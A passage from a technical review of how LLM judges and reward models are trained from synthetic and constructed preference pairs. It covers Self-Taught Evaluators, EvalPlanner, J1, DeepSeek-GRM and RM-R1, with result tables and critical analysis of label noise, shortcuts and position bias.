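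The loop could partly correct the preference for high scores by balancing the judge pairs so that the chosen judgment has the higher score in only half of them. This simple step, which the published Meta-Rewarding procedure does not include, would stop the loop from teaching the judge to be generous across the board. A builder who does not balance the pairs should at least record, in every round, how often the higher score wins and how often the verdict stays the same when the order of the judgments is changed. In Meta-Rewarding, both figures would have revealed the problem before the second round of judge training began. Balancing does not make the remaining labels correct, though. If a meta-judge chooses by score and position, its choices carry little information once those are held constant, and the loop then needs information about which judgment is correct from a source other than the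 model's opinion of its own work.

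## Building response pairs whose better answer is known in advance

One such source is how the responses are produced, as in the synthetic contrasting pairs mentioned earlier. It is hard to write a response that is reliably worse without being obviously bad, but a good answer to a slightly different question often meets both conditions. For example, a clear explanation of "bigger fish to fry" is a bad answer for someone who asked about "smaller fish to fry". That example comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which used this method for part of LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs for testing judges. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, August 2024) used it to train a judge.

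### The procedure

The seed model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A second open-weight model, Mixtral, did much of the writing. One round runs as follows.

1. Mixtral sorts a large pool of human-written instructions into categories. The pool is WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers kept the 20,582 instructions in the reasoning category, which they expected to be challenging.
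2. Mixtral answers each instruction in the ordinary way. This is the better response.
3. Mixtral reads the instruction and the answer, writes a modified instruction that is closely related but has a different meaning, and answers the modified one as well as it can. This is the worse response to the original instruction.
4. The two responses go into a judging prompt in random order, and the judge writes 15 judgments of the pair.
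5. The loop discards every judgment whose verdict disagrees with the constructed label, then keeps one of the remaining judgments at random. If none remain, the pair drops out.
6. The loop balances the data so that the first and the second response win equally often. Otherwise the model could learn to favor a position.
7. The seed model is fine-tuned on the kept judgments and becomes the judge for the next round.

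Each round fine-tunes the original seed model, not the previous round's judge. The previous judge influences the new one only through the judgments it wrote, so a bad update to its weights does not carry over directly. In the first round, Mixtral wrote the judgments as well. As the judge improves, it should reach the correct verdict on more pairs, so harder pairs gradually enter the training set.

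The procedure is rejection sampling applied to judgments. It needs about 309,000 judgments per round but none of the comparisons between judgments that made Meta-Rewarding compute-intensive.

### Five rounds of training

Wang and colleagues tested the judge on RewardBench, MT-Bench and the validation split of HelpSteer2. People compared chat responses for MT-Bench and rated responses for HelpSteer2. The last two columns give the judge's agreement with these human judgments, averaged over both response orders.

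| Round | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
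| 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

The rise from 75.4 to 88.3 on RewardBench slightly overstates the gain. The seed's score, published in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), includes a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. The trained judges' scores are unweighted averages of the four sections in the table. The seed averages about 76 on those four sections, so the comparable gain is about 12 points.

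Almost 8 of those 12 points came in the first round, when the seed learned from Mixtral's judgments. The later rounds, in which the Llama judge learned from its own judgments, added 4.4 points. Chat Hard, a section of trick questions and subtly different instructions, accounts for 3.8 of them. Reasoning fell by 1.6 points over the same rounds, although every training instruction came from the reasoning category. Easy Chat fell from 97.6 to 96.6, but that is a difference of only about four of 358 pairs, too few to mean much.

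Agreement with people rose much less. The MT-Bench score rose by 1.1 points, but it moved by 1.4 points between some successive rounds, so this is not a clear improvement. The model may have had little room to improve, since GPT-4 reached only 79.1. The 5.5-point gain on HelpSteer2 is more convincing, and position-consistent accuracy also rose there, from 56.5% to 60.6%.

Balancing the labels did not remove position bias. On RewardBench, the final judge was right on 91.1% of pairs when the better response came second and on 85.5% when it came first.

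When Llama wrote both the responses and the judgments, without Mixtral, the first round ended at 81.4 instead of 83.9, still about 5 points above the seed. The published five-round run used Mixtral, so its result doesn't show what a model can achieve by teaching itself from start to finish.

### Synthetic pairs compared with human labels

HelpSteer2 also has a training set, with about 10,000 human annotations. Wang and colleagues applied the same method to it, using the human ratings instead of constructed labels to decide which verdict was correct. The resulting judge scored 85.6 on RewardBench after one round and 87.0 at best. On the published figures, the judge trained on synthetic pairs scored 1.3 points higher than that best result. A reward model trained on the same human labels scored slightly higher than both judges, at 88.8.

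These results suggest that synthetic pairs did about as well as 10,000 human annotations on RewardBench, which is impressive given how little they cost. The 1.3-point lead is not strong evidence that synthetic pairs are better. The standard error of a RewardBench average at this level is roughly 0.6 points, so the lead is about one and a half standard errors of the difference. The lead also comes entirely from Chat Hard, where the synthetic judge scored 84.2 and the judges trained on human labels scored at most 77.2. On the other three sections, the synthetic judge averaged 89.7, below the two best human-label judges at 90.3 and 91.3.

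One round of training on mixtures of the two sources gave a best score of 85.8, barely above the 85.6 from human labels alone. Fine-tuning a judge on HelpSteer2 and then using it to judge the synthetic pairs led to scores of 87.0 and 86.6 in two rounds.

### Which pairs teach the most

Wang and colleagues also compared four sources of training pairs after one round. The seed model's average below covers the same four sections as the other averages.

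| Source of the pairs | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | 76.1 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Human preferences about harmful requests | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| School mathematics, right against wrong answers | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| WildChat coding instructions | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| WildChat reasoning instructions | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

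Safety data helped most with safety, and mathematics data helped most with reasoning. But coding pairs also raised the Safety score by 16 points and mathematics pairs by 10, so part of the safety gain probably comes from general practice in judging. For Chat Hard, however, only the reasoning instructions helped.

The researchers also tried asking for a bad answer directly, without first modifying the instruction. This scored 80.7, compared with 83.8 for the main method. The likely reason is a problem Zeng and colleagues had found earlier. When they asked GPT-4 for unhelpful answers that looked right, most of the answers were either correct or obviously wrong. Correct answers are then falsely labeled as bad in the data, and the judge learns little from obviously wrong ones.

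### When the constructed label is wrong

The method assumes that the answer to the modified instruction is worse. Wang and colleagues do not report checking this assumption, and the training example they print suggests that it can be wrong. In that example, a user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses apply the same formula with 12,000 as the base and get 35%. The only real difference is that one calls the result a percentage difference and the other calls it a percentage increase.

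In the kept judgment, the judge gives both responses full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, then prefers the first on the grounds that "percentage difference" is the more specific term. One could just as well prefer "percentage increase", which makes clear which number is the base. Neither response mentions that going from 16,200 to 12,000 is a 26% drop. Fine-tuning on this example trains the judge to invent a reason for choosing between two equally good answers.

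Such near-duplicates are a known problem with this method. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a similar but different instruction, it turned a question about why people feel remorse into one about why they feel guilt, and an answer to either would serve for both. ChatGPT, the weaker model, almost always failed at the task. Zeng and colleagues therefore checked every pair by hand and repaired or discarded the bad ones, which a large automatic loop cannot do.

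The supposedly better response can also be wrong. In one LLMBar candidate, the instruction asked for the surface area of a cube with side 4, and the supposedly better response, written by a small model, gave 144 instead of 96. The "worse" response gave the general formula, $6s^2$, which would have led the user to the right number. Zeng and colleagues corrected the 144 by hand. Such errors are probably more common when the instructions are hard, and Wang and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones.

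It is tempting to think that the filter on verdicts removes mislabeled pairs, since a good judge would disagree with a false label. But the filter keeps a pair if even one of 15 judgments agrees with the label. As an illustration, suppose that the samples are independent and that each one agrees with the label with probability $p$. The pair then survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{15}.$$

If the label is false and the judge agrees with it only 10% of the time, the filter still keeps the pair in 79% of cases. If the two responses are equally good and the judge picks at random, the filter keeps the pair almost every time. If 10% of all pairs have false labels, and the filter keeps 79% of those and every correctly labeled pair, then 8.1% of the remaining pairs have false labels.

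The 79% is an upper estimate if the 10% is an average over many pairs. A judge is usually more certain about some pairs than others, and this variation lowers the overall survival rate because the survival curve flattens as $p$ grows. In the extreme case, the judge always agrees with the false label on a tenth of the mislabeled pairs and never on the rest, so only 10% survive.

A stricter filter would keep a pair only if at least 8 of the 15 verdicts match the label. With $p$ at 10%, almost no false labels would survive. However, a correctly labeled but difficult pair, which the judge gets right 30% of the time, would survive only 5% of the time instead of 99.5%. The loop would then lose most of the pairs the judge could learn something new from. No threshold on the verdicts alone can separate hard pairs from mislabeled ones, because the judge disagrees with the label in both cases.

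### How common label errors are

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations for testing judges. One conversation in each pair contains a single planted flaw, such as a made-up answer or a forgotten instruction. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs and then checked them in three automatic stages, which removed 379, or almost a third. The checks also required a reference document to support all other claims, so not every rejected pair had a false label.

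Tang and colleagues then read 120 of the remaining informative pairs themselves and found problems in 17, or 14% (95% interval about 8% to 20%). In some of those pairs, the only problem was that the flaw fitted more than one category, so the share in which the wrong conversation counts as better must be lower. The problems were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest.

They also fine-tuned a small model separately on each of three difficulty bands, with the same number of pairs from each. Training on the easiest band gave more than twice the score of training on the hardest. Label errors could explain the gap, but the hardest pairs may also have been too hard for a 4-billion-parameter model to learn from. The test used audited clean pairs, which are probably easier than average and so more like the easy band.

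These figures do not carry over directly to Self-Taught Evaluators, which built its pairs differently. But those older pairs are unlikely to be cleaner, because a much stronger model wrote the *RankJudge* pairs, and they went through checks that the 2024 procedure lacks.

Constructed labels can be useful without being perfect, because the alternatives are noisy too. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), labels from a language model matched the original human choices on 68% of chat comparisons. The other 32% were not necessarily mistakes, since Zeng and colleagues cite agreement between human annotators of only 63% and 66% on two similar datasets. Estimates of noise also depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives much lower estimates for some common preference datasets, such as 6.1% for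 UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model.

Training also tolerates a fair amount of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels and still scored 75.7% when half of them were arbitrary. Errors in constructed pairs are a greater concern because they cluster where two instructions are nearly the same or where the actor cannot solve the problem, and the judge may learn a consistent bias from them, such as favoring confident wrong answers. Checking a hundred or so pairs by hand before training takes little time and would reveal at least the worst problems.

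### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even when the label is correct, the filter checks only the verdict. A judge that cannot tell the responses apart will almost certainly reach the correct verdict by luck at least once in 15 attempts, and the loop then trains on whatever reasoning came with it.

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in judges for models that read images as well as text. For questions with short answers, they built pairs in two ways. One used the known correct answer as the better response. The other used the most common of 16 sampled answers, which might be wrong. The judge trained on the most common answers did 8.6% and 9.5% better on two sets of questions. Part of the advantage came from having more training data, because more of those pairs passed the filter, but some of it remained when the amounts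 of data were equal.

Lin and colleagues suspect that a correct label does not guarantee sound reasoning, and they show a judgment that reached the right verdict based on style while missing a factual error. This would explain the result. If the model rarely finds the known answer itself, a correct verdict is often a lucky guess. The model can usually reach the majority answer by reasoning, so its verdict is more likely to follow from its justification.

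Their filter also requires a correct verdict in both response orders. The share of data that passed rose from 19% to 43% over four rounds. That could mean the judge improved, but the share would also rise if the judge were learning quirks of the constructed labels. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, later reasoning was better in 55% of cases and earlier reasoning in 10%. This favors the explanation that the judge improved, but the sample is very small.

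### Spotting the answer to another question

A judge can get every correctly labeled pair in the Self-Taught Evaluators data right by detecting which response answers a different question, without assessing quality. That skill is of limited use in a self-rewarding loop, because all the candidates are attempts at the same prompt and differ mainly in accuracy, completeness or clarity.

The results give some reason to worry. The gain was largest on Chat Hard, where, according to Lambert and colleagues, 226 of the 456 pairs come from the two parts of LLMBar that use the same trick, so about half of the section tests almost exactly what the judge was trained to do. On MT-Bench, where people compared real attempts at the same question, the judge barely improved.

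However, the shortcut cannot explain all of the improvement. Training on human HelpSteer2 labels, which involve no modified instructions, raised Chat Hard from 58.9 to 77.2, so most of the gain is possible without the shortcut. The coding pairs also used modified instructions, but they left Chat Hard slightly below the seed model. Accuracy also improved on HelpSteer2, where the responses are ordinary and few are likely to answer the wrong question. The shortcut probably accounts for some of the 7 points by which synthetic pairs beat human labels on Chat Hard, and for less of the remaining improvement.

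Separate scores for the two halves of Chat Hard would help settle this. A builder can also test the training pairs by measuring how often the better response is the one whose text is more similar to the instruction. If that rule is nearly always right, the judge will learn little about quality from them. Length is worth checking in the same way, because the better response comes from an ordinary prompt and the worse one from a longer prompt that already contains the better response, so the two may differ in form as well as content.

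J1 and EvalPlanner, another later judge trained to reason, reuse this data, so they may have inherited the shortcut along with the labels.

### Harder and cleaner contrasts

Planting an error in an otherwise relevant answer keeps the judge from finding the worse answer just by spotting which one is off topic. For image descriptions, Lin and colleagues had the model write two descriptions and then change details in one of them while keeping its style and length, for instance by turning skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories into colonial buildings of 10 to 15. Over four rounds, a judge with 11 billion parameters improved from 38.3% to 53.8% on one benchmark and from 49.9% to 53.9% on another. Its safety score hardly changed, from 31.7% to 32.9%, which the researchers attribute to the lack of harmful content in the training pairs. The judge seems to learn mostly the kinds of error that the loop plants.

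Planted errors also give the judge a shortcut. If one response is an edited copy of the other, the judge can look only at what differs between them. Tang and colleagues therefore generate the two conversations separately and put both assistants in the same difficult situation. When the flaw is a made-up answer, for example, the user asks an unanswerable question in both conversations, and the better assistant admits that it does not know. If only the flawed conversation contained such a question, the judge could learn that any conversation with an unanswerable question is the worse one. The flawed turn must also match the others in tone and length.

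This construction records the flaw's location and type, so a judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Tang and colleagues use this rule for testing, but it would also make a much better training filter than checking the verdict alone. On a pair with five turns and seven possible types of flaw, a judge guessing at random has a 1 in 70 chance of getting all three right. With 15 attempts, its chance of getting all three right at least once is about 19%, compared with nearly 100% for the verdict alone.

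Errors produced by a fixed method may still become too easy to catch as the judge improves. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train an error generator together with the process reward model that has to catch its errors. A process reward model checks each step of a solution instead of the whole. The generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematical solution. It earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong but the reward model catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 for a correct classification and −1 for an incorrect one.

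The errors became subtler during training. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the probability for each of two scenarios correctly but weighted them equally when averaging, which gave 1/4. One scenario is twice as likely as the other, so the right answer is 2/9. To keep the reward model able to detect earlier kinds of error, its training data included steps from past versions of the generator.

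Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide four larger models through mathematics problems and report accuracy 3.4 points higher than with the strongest earlier method. An unweighted average of their benchmark scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The reward model still missed some errors, especially theorems applied where their conditions do not hold, perhaps because the generator rarely produced such errors.

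The approach depends on a reliable way to tell whether a rewritten step is really wrong. Juneja and colleagues use rules that compare it with a step from a known correct solution, including tests of algebraic equivalence, numerical values and units. Without that check, the generator's easiest way to get a supposedly bad response past a good judge would be to write a good one, and the loop would then train the judge to reject good responses. Open-ended answers have no comparable rules, so the generator's reward would need some other evidence that the response is worse.

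## Teaching the judge to plan and to reason before its verdict

A constructed label gives the correct verdict but no reasoning for the judge to learn from. In Self-Taught Evaluators, the judge found its reasoning by trial and error, using one general prompt for every kind of instruction. But assessing an essay takes different steps from checking a proof. EvalPlanner has the judge write an *evaluation plan* for each instruction and then follow it. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2025), Saha, Li and colleagues trained this judge on constructed pairs, without any human-written judgments.

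### How EvalPlanner works

In one example, the user provides a short text about a French pub called The Phoenix and asks for only its name and the type of establishment. Response A gives both but adds the location and price range, while Response B gives only what was requested. The judge's plan is to check that both attributes are there, compare their values with the text, and look for anything extra. The judge then applies each step to both responses and picks B because A added information the user had not requested.

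The plan also contains a questionable reference answer. It gives the type of establishment as "French pub", although "French" more likely describes the food, so the judge marks both responses down for writing only "pub". The mistake does no harm here because it affects both responses equally, but if only one had written "French pub", it would have gained an undeserved advantage.

For an instruction $x$ and responses $a$ and $b$, the probability of a verdict $y$ is

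$$p_\theta(y \mid x,a,b) = \sum_{z}\sum_{e} p_\theta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(e \mid z,x,a,b)\; p_\theta(y \mid e,z,x,a,b),$$

where $z$ is the plan and $e$ its execution. The factor for the plan contains neither $a$ nor $b$, because the model writes the plan from the instruction alone. This should keep it from choosing criteria that suit a response it already prefers. The sums run over every possible plan and execution, so nobody computes them. In training the model samples a few of each, and in use it writes one plan and one execution.

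Training uses about 22,000 response pairs. Of these, 17,588 come from the WildChat data of Self-Taught Evaluators and 4,141 from MATH, a set of competition problems. In each MATH pair, the worse response has a wrong final answer.

1. The seed model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes five plans for each instruction.
2. It executes every plan eight times, four times with the responses in each order. That makes 5 × 8 = 40 judgments per instruction.
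3. Within each combination of plan and order, every judgment with the right verdict forms a preference pair with every judgment that has the wrong one.
4. The model is fine-tuned on one randomly chosen correct judgment for each of the first 5,000 instructions.
5. DPO trains it on the preference pairs from the same 5,000 instructions.
6. The resulting model writes new plans and executions for the other 17,000 or so instructions, and a second round of DPO trains on those.

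If $c$ of the four judgments for one plan and order are correct, they form $c(4-c)$ pairs, which is at most four. An instruction therefore yields at most 40 pairs. If each judgment has an independent 80% chance of being correct, an instruction yields about 19 pairs on average. Instructions that the judge always gets right, or always gets wrong, yield none.

The formula fits the first round of data better than it fits the finished judge. The finished judge receives an ordinary pairwise prompt containing both responses and writes the plan, the execution and the verdict in a single output, so it can adapt the plan to the responses. The plans for the second round also come from outputs like this. Saha and colleagues did not test whether hiding the responses from the planner makes a difference.

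### Where the gains came from

The full procedure raised the RewardBench score from 84.0 to 93.9. To find out which parts mattered, Saha and colleagues trained smaller versions on 2,500 MATH instructions.

| Judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Seed model | 84.0 |
| Fine-tuned to give only a verdict | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned on plans, executions and verdicts | 86.8 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 90.5 |

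Training the model to write out its reasoning added only 0.6 points over training it on verdicts alone, and a difference that small could be chance. DPO added 3.7 points. The table includes no model trained with DPO on verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of that gain depends on the reasoning.

The form of the plan seemed to matter more. Free plans, whose content the model decides, scored 86.8. Plans restricted to a list of criteria scored 83.9 and plans restricted to verification questions scored 84.8, both below the 86.2 of the judge that gives no reasons. The score for free plans equals that of the fine-tuned judge in the table, so this comparison probably took place before DPO, and DPO might narrow the gap.

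Part of the advantage may come from the model solving the task rather than planning the assessment. The free-plan prompt invites the model to include a worked reference answer, and a list of criteria helps little in checking a mathematical solution. In one published plan for a geometry question, the model calculates the angle as 76° before assessing any response.

Free plans can also add requirements that aren't in the task. One coding task is to write a function that splits a string into balanced groups of parentheses. The model's plan includes a test that requires an error for unbalanced strings, although the task specifies that the groups are balanced, so a correct function could fail the test. The plan also includes running the function, which a judge that only writes text has to simulate.

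The WildChat pairs may teach the judge a shortcut, which is to spot the response that answers a different question. MATH pairs do not offer this shortcut because both responses attempt the same problem. Training on MATH pairs alone still raised the Chat Hard score from 70.2 to 79.8, while training on the same number of WildChat instructions raised it to 82.9. This is further evidence that most of the gain does not depend on the shortcut. On the Reasoning section, the judge trained on MATH scored higher than the one trained on WildChat, with 93.4 against 89.3.

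A second DPO round helped more than extra data. Training for one round scored 92.3 on 5,000 pairs and 92.5 on all 22,000, while splitting the same 22,000 over two rounds scored 93.9. Saha and colleagues attribute the gain to fresh judgments from the improved model. But each training run stopped after at most 1,000 steps, so the two-round version may also have trained longer.

### Does DPO train the plan?

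Saha and colleagues say that DPO improves both the plans and their execution. Their definition of the preference pairs suggests otherwise. In every pair, the chosen and the rejected judgment begin with the same plan and differ only after it. The log-probability of a judgment splits into a part for the plan and a part for everything that follows:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z,e,y \mid x,a,b) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x,a,b) + \log \pi_\theta(e,y \mid z,x,a,b).$$

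With $h$ as in the DPO loss, and the subscripts $w$ and $l$ for the chosen and the rejected judgment, the difference inside the loss is

$$\big[h(z) + h(e_w,y_w \mid z)\big] - \big[h(z) + h(e_l,y_l \mid z)\big] = h(e_w,y_w \mid z) - h(e_l,y_l \mid z).$$

The term for the plan cancels, so the DPO loss does not depend on the probability the model gives to the plan. DPO therefore teaches the model to execute a given plan well, but does not directly teach it to prefer one plan to another. The plans may still change, because the same weights produce both the plan and its execution, but nothing steers that change towards better plans.

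This is an inference from the published definition. It would be wrong if the training data included pairs whose chosen and rejected judgments had different plans, or if the loss had an extra term that raised the likelihood of the whole chosen judgment. Saha and colleagues describe neither in the main text or the appendix, though their code could contain something that the paper leaves out.

The initial fine-tuning trains the plans weakly. It picks one correct judgment at random for each instruction, so a plan that led to the right verdict all eight times is twice as likely to appear in the training example as one that did so four times out of eight. Since DPO came after this step and added most of the improvement, EvalPlanner is probably better evidence for training a judge to carry out plans than for training it to write them.

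Another result fits this reading. With four executions per plan, increasing the plans from three to five raised the score from 88.8 to 89.3, and doubling the executions to eight then raised it to 90.5. However, the maximum number of preference pairs per instruction also rose, from 6 to 10 to 40, so the amount of data could explain the pattern equally well.

A cleaner test would give the final judge plans from the fine-tuned model. If DPO improved only the execution, the judge should do as well with those plans as with its own. To train the plans directly, a builder could pair a plan that often leads to the right verdict with one that rarely does. With only eight executions per plan, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 18 points, so only large differences between plans would be worth using.

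### J1: reinforcement learning on the same pairs

GRPO extends the idea behind the second DPO round by sampling new judgments from the current model throughout training. J1, from May 2025, applies it to the same 22,000 pairs. For each pair, the model writes five judgments, and each receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to reduce position bias in three ways. For their main models, they put both orders of each pair into the same training batch. In a variant, they rewarded a judgment only if the model picked the better response in both orders. They also trained a pointwise judge, which cannot have position bias.

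The consistency reward penalizes position bias, which the correctness reward can miss. A judge that always picks the first response still earns the correctness reward half the time, but it never earns the consistency reward.

The pointwise judge trains on the same pairwise labels, so no one has to assign each response a correct score. The judge reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10, and both scores in a pair earn a reward if the better response gets the higher one. This teaches the judge to rank responses to the same prompt, which is what a self-rewarding loop needs. The training does not give an 8 the same meaning across prompts, so the scores would be less reliable for a loop that keeps every response above a fixed score.

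The table gives the results on the 12,700 pairs of PPE Correctness. "Undecided" means that a pairwise judge was right with the two responses in one order but not the other, or that a pointwise judge gave both responses the same score. The shares of right verdicts and of ties come from Whitehouse and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Judge | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right minus wrong |
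|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise 8B, seed | 30.2% | 21.4% | 48.4% | 8.8 |
| Pairwise 8B, EvalPlanner | 37.3% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 5.4 |
| Pairwise 8B, J1 with one random order | 38.3% | 22.4% | 39.3% | 15.9 |
| Pairwise 8B, J1 with both orders | 39.1% | 21.5% | 39.4% | 17.6 |
| Pairwise 8B, J1 with consistency reward | 43.9% | 27.3% | 28.8% | 16.6 |
| Pairwise 70B, J1 with both orders | 61.2% | 16.0% | 22.8% | 45.2 |
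| Pointwise 8B, seed | 42.9% | 32.0% | 25.1% | 10.9 |
| Pointwise 8B, J1 | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 17.0 |
| Pointwise 70B, J1 | 65.0% | 21.3% | 13.7% | 43.7 |

Whitehouse and colleagues' own figures for verdicts that flipped with the order of the responses are up to about five points lower than the undecided share, perhaps because some verdicts were unreadable.

They conclude that the pointwise judge is better by the stricter measure, at 53.8% against 39.1%. But the consistency reward and the pointwise format mostly turn undecided pairs into decided ones, and many of the new decisions are wrong. Compared with training on both orders, the consistency reward raised the share of right verdicts by 4.8 points and the share of wrong ones by 5.8.

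For a loop that judges every pair in both orders and discards the undecided ones, the last column matters more. If the remaining errors are random, the average DPO signal per candidate pair is proportional to the percentage of pairs judged correctly minus the percentage judged incorrectly. The three best 8B judges are practically tied on this measure, at 16.6, 17.0 and 17.6, but they differ in how clean their data is. The pairwise judge trained on both orders decides 61% of pairs and is right on 65% of those, while the pointwise judge decides 91% and is right on 59%. The pointwise judge still needs less compute when there are many responses.

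The 70B pairwise and pointwise judges each get 60.0% of JudgeBench pairs right. The 8B judge trained with the consistency reward still has a clear position bias on this benchmark, getting 52.3% of pairs right in one order and 64.6% in the other. The seed model had a stronger bias in the opposite direction, so training reduced the bias and reversed it.

With a single score per response, the 70B pointwise judge matched 50.6% of the human votes in PPE Preference, compared with 66.3% for its pairwise counterpart. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the pointwise judge's accuracy to 65.1%. The published accuracy seems to count ties as misses, since the single-score results on PPE Correctness equal the shares of correct verdicts in the table. Many of the single-score misses on human votes were therefore probably ties, which averaging breaks.

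### Planning first or just thinking

J1 trains on EvalPlanner's data, so it also provides a way to test the effect of planning. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one 8B judge with a plain thinking prompt and another with a prompt that requires a plan, its execution and a verdict in separate sections.

| 8B judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
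|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking prompt | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| Plan-and-execute prompt | 59.1 | 58.9 | 85.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 |
| Thinking prompt, −1 for a wrong verdict | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |

The first two rows average 61.5 and 61.7, so the explicit plan made no overall difference. With the plan, scores were higher on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval and slightly lower on PPE Preference and RM-Bench. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are too small for gaps of about two points to mean much.

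The last row indicates roughly how much results vary between runs. Whitehouse and colleagues interpret it as a slight loss from negative rewards. But GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so rewards of 1 and −1 give exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Unless the code treats unreadable verdicts differently, the two judges received the same training signal. They still differ by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, which is more than the difference between the two prompts on those benchmarks.

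The experiment suggests that a separate planning section is unnecessary when the judge already does similar work in its reasoning, not that planning itself is useless. The plain thinking prompt asks for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer, which is most of what EvalPlanner puts into a plan. Under this prompt, the judge wrote out criteria and reference answers, and its pairwise judgments settled at around 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The experiment covers only the 8B model, and a larger one might make better use of a plan.

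The choice of training algorithm probably matters more for 8B models than for 70B models. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B EvalPlanner, which scored 83.0 on RewardBench, while J1, trained with GRPO, scored 85.7. The 8B EvalPlanner barely beat chance on PPE Correctness. At 70B, EvalPlanner scored 93.8 on RewardBench and J1 scored 93.3, so GRPO no longer had an advantage there.

### Principles and rubrics learned from labeled preferences

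Other judges write their criteria first but learn from existing preference datasets instead of constructed pairs. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which reads an instruction with all its responses, writes principles for assessing them, then critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10. The model writes these principles after seeing the responses, whereas EvalPlanner writes its first-round plans without seeing them. DeepSeek-GRM's principles can therefore focus on how the responses differ, but the model can also tailor them to the response it favors.

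Before training anything, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help an ordinary model. On Chat Hard, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles and 75.9 with its own. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open-weight model, rose from 59.1 to 64.0. On pairs that test exact instruction following, both did slightly worse with their own principles. When the researchers kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to a correct judgment, the Chat Hard scores rose to 77.8 for GPT-4o and 68.0 for Gemma. These scores overstate what good principles can do, because the selection used the right answers to the same test pairs. Even so, it is fairly clear that merely asking a model for criteria is not enough.

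The training starts with rejection sampling. An older DeepSeek model writes three judgments for each input, and Liu and colleagues discard the wrong judgments and any input on which all three are right. Because some inputs never yield a correct judgment, they also sample judgments after telling the model which response is best. The model sometimes skips the real critique in these judgments, especially on reasoning tasks. Anyone who gives a judge the answer to get more training data could have the same problem. GRPO then trains the model on 237,000 labeled examples, with a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise.

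Liu and colleagues' DeepSeek-GRM, built on Gemma-2-27B, averaged 69.9 over four benchmark scores, while a version without principles (the judging criteria) averaged 67.5. The judges in J1's prompt comparison could write criteria under either prompt, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Sampling 32 judgments per input and adding up the scores raised the average from 69.9 to 71.0. A separate model, trained to predict whether a judgment is correct, raised it to 72.8 by keeping only the half of the judgments it rated most likely to be correct. Like a meta-judge, this model evaluates judgments, but it was trained on labeled outcomes instead of its own judgments, so it can in principle correct errors that the judge makes every time.

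*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, May 2025) has the judge prepare differently for chat and reasoning prompts. The judge first classifies the prompt as one or the other. For chat, it writes a rubric with weights and explains them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its solution. In training, the judge first imitates about 8,700 judgments by stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were given the preferred response and had to justify it. The judge is then trained with GRPO on labeled preferences.

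Starting from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues added the parts one at a time.

| Version | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 85.8 | 74.3 | 86.3 |
| GRPO alone | 89.5 | 81.5 | 94.4 |
| With rubrics | 90.1 | 82.5 | 94.2 |
| With rubrics and task types | 90.8 | 82.6 | 96.3 |
| Full method, with imitation first | 91.4 | 83.1 | 95.2 |

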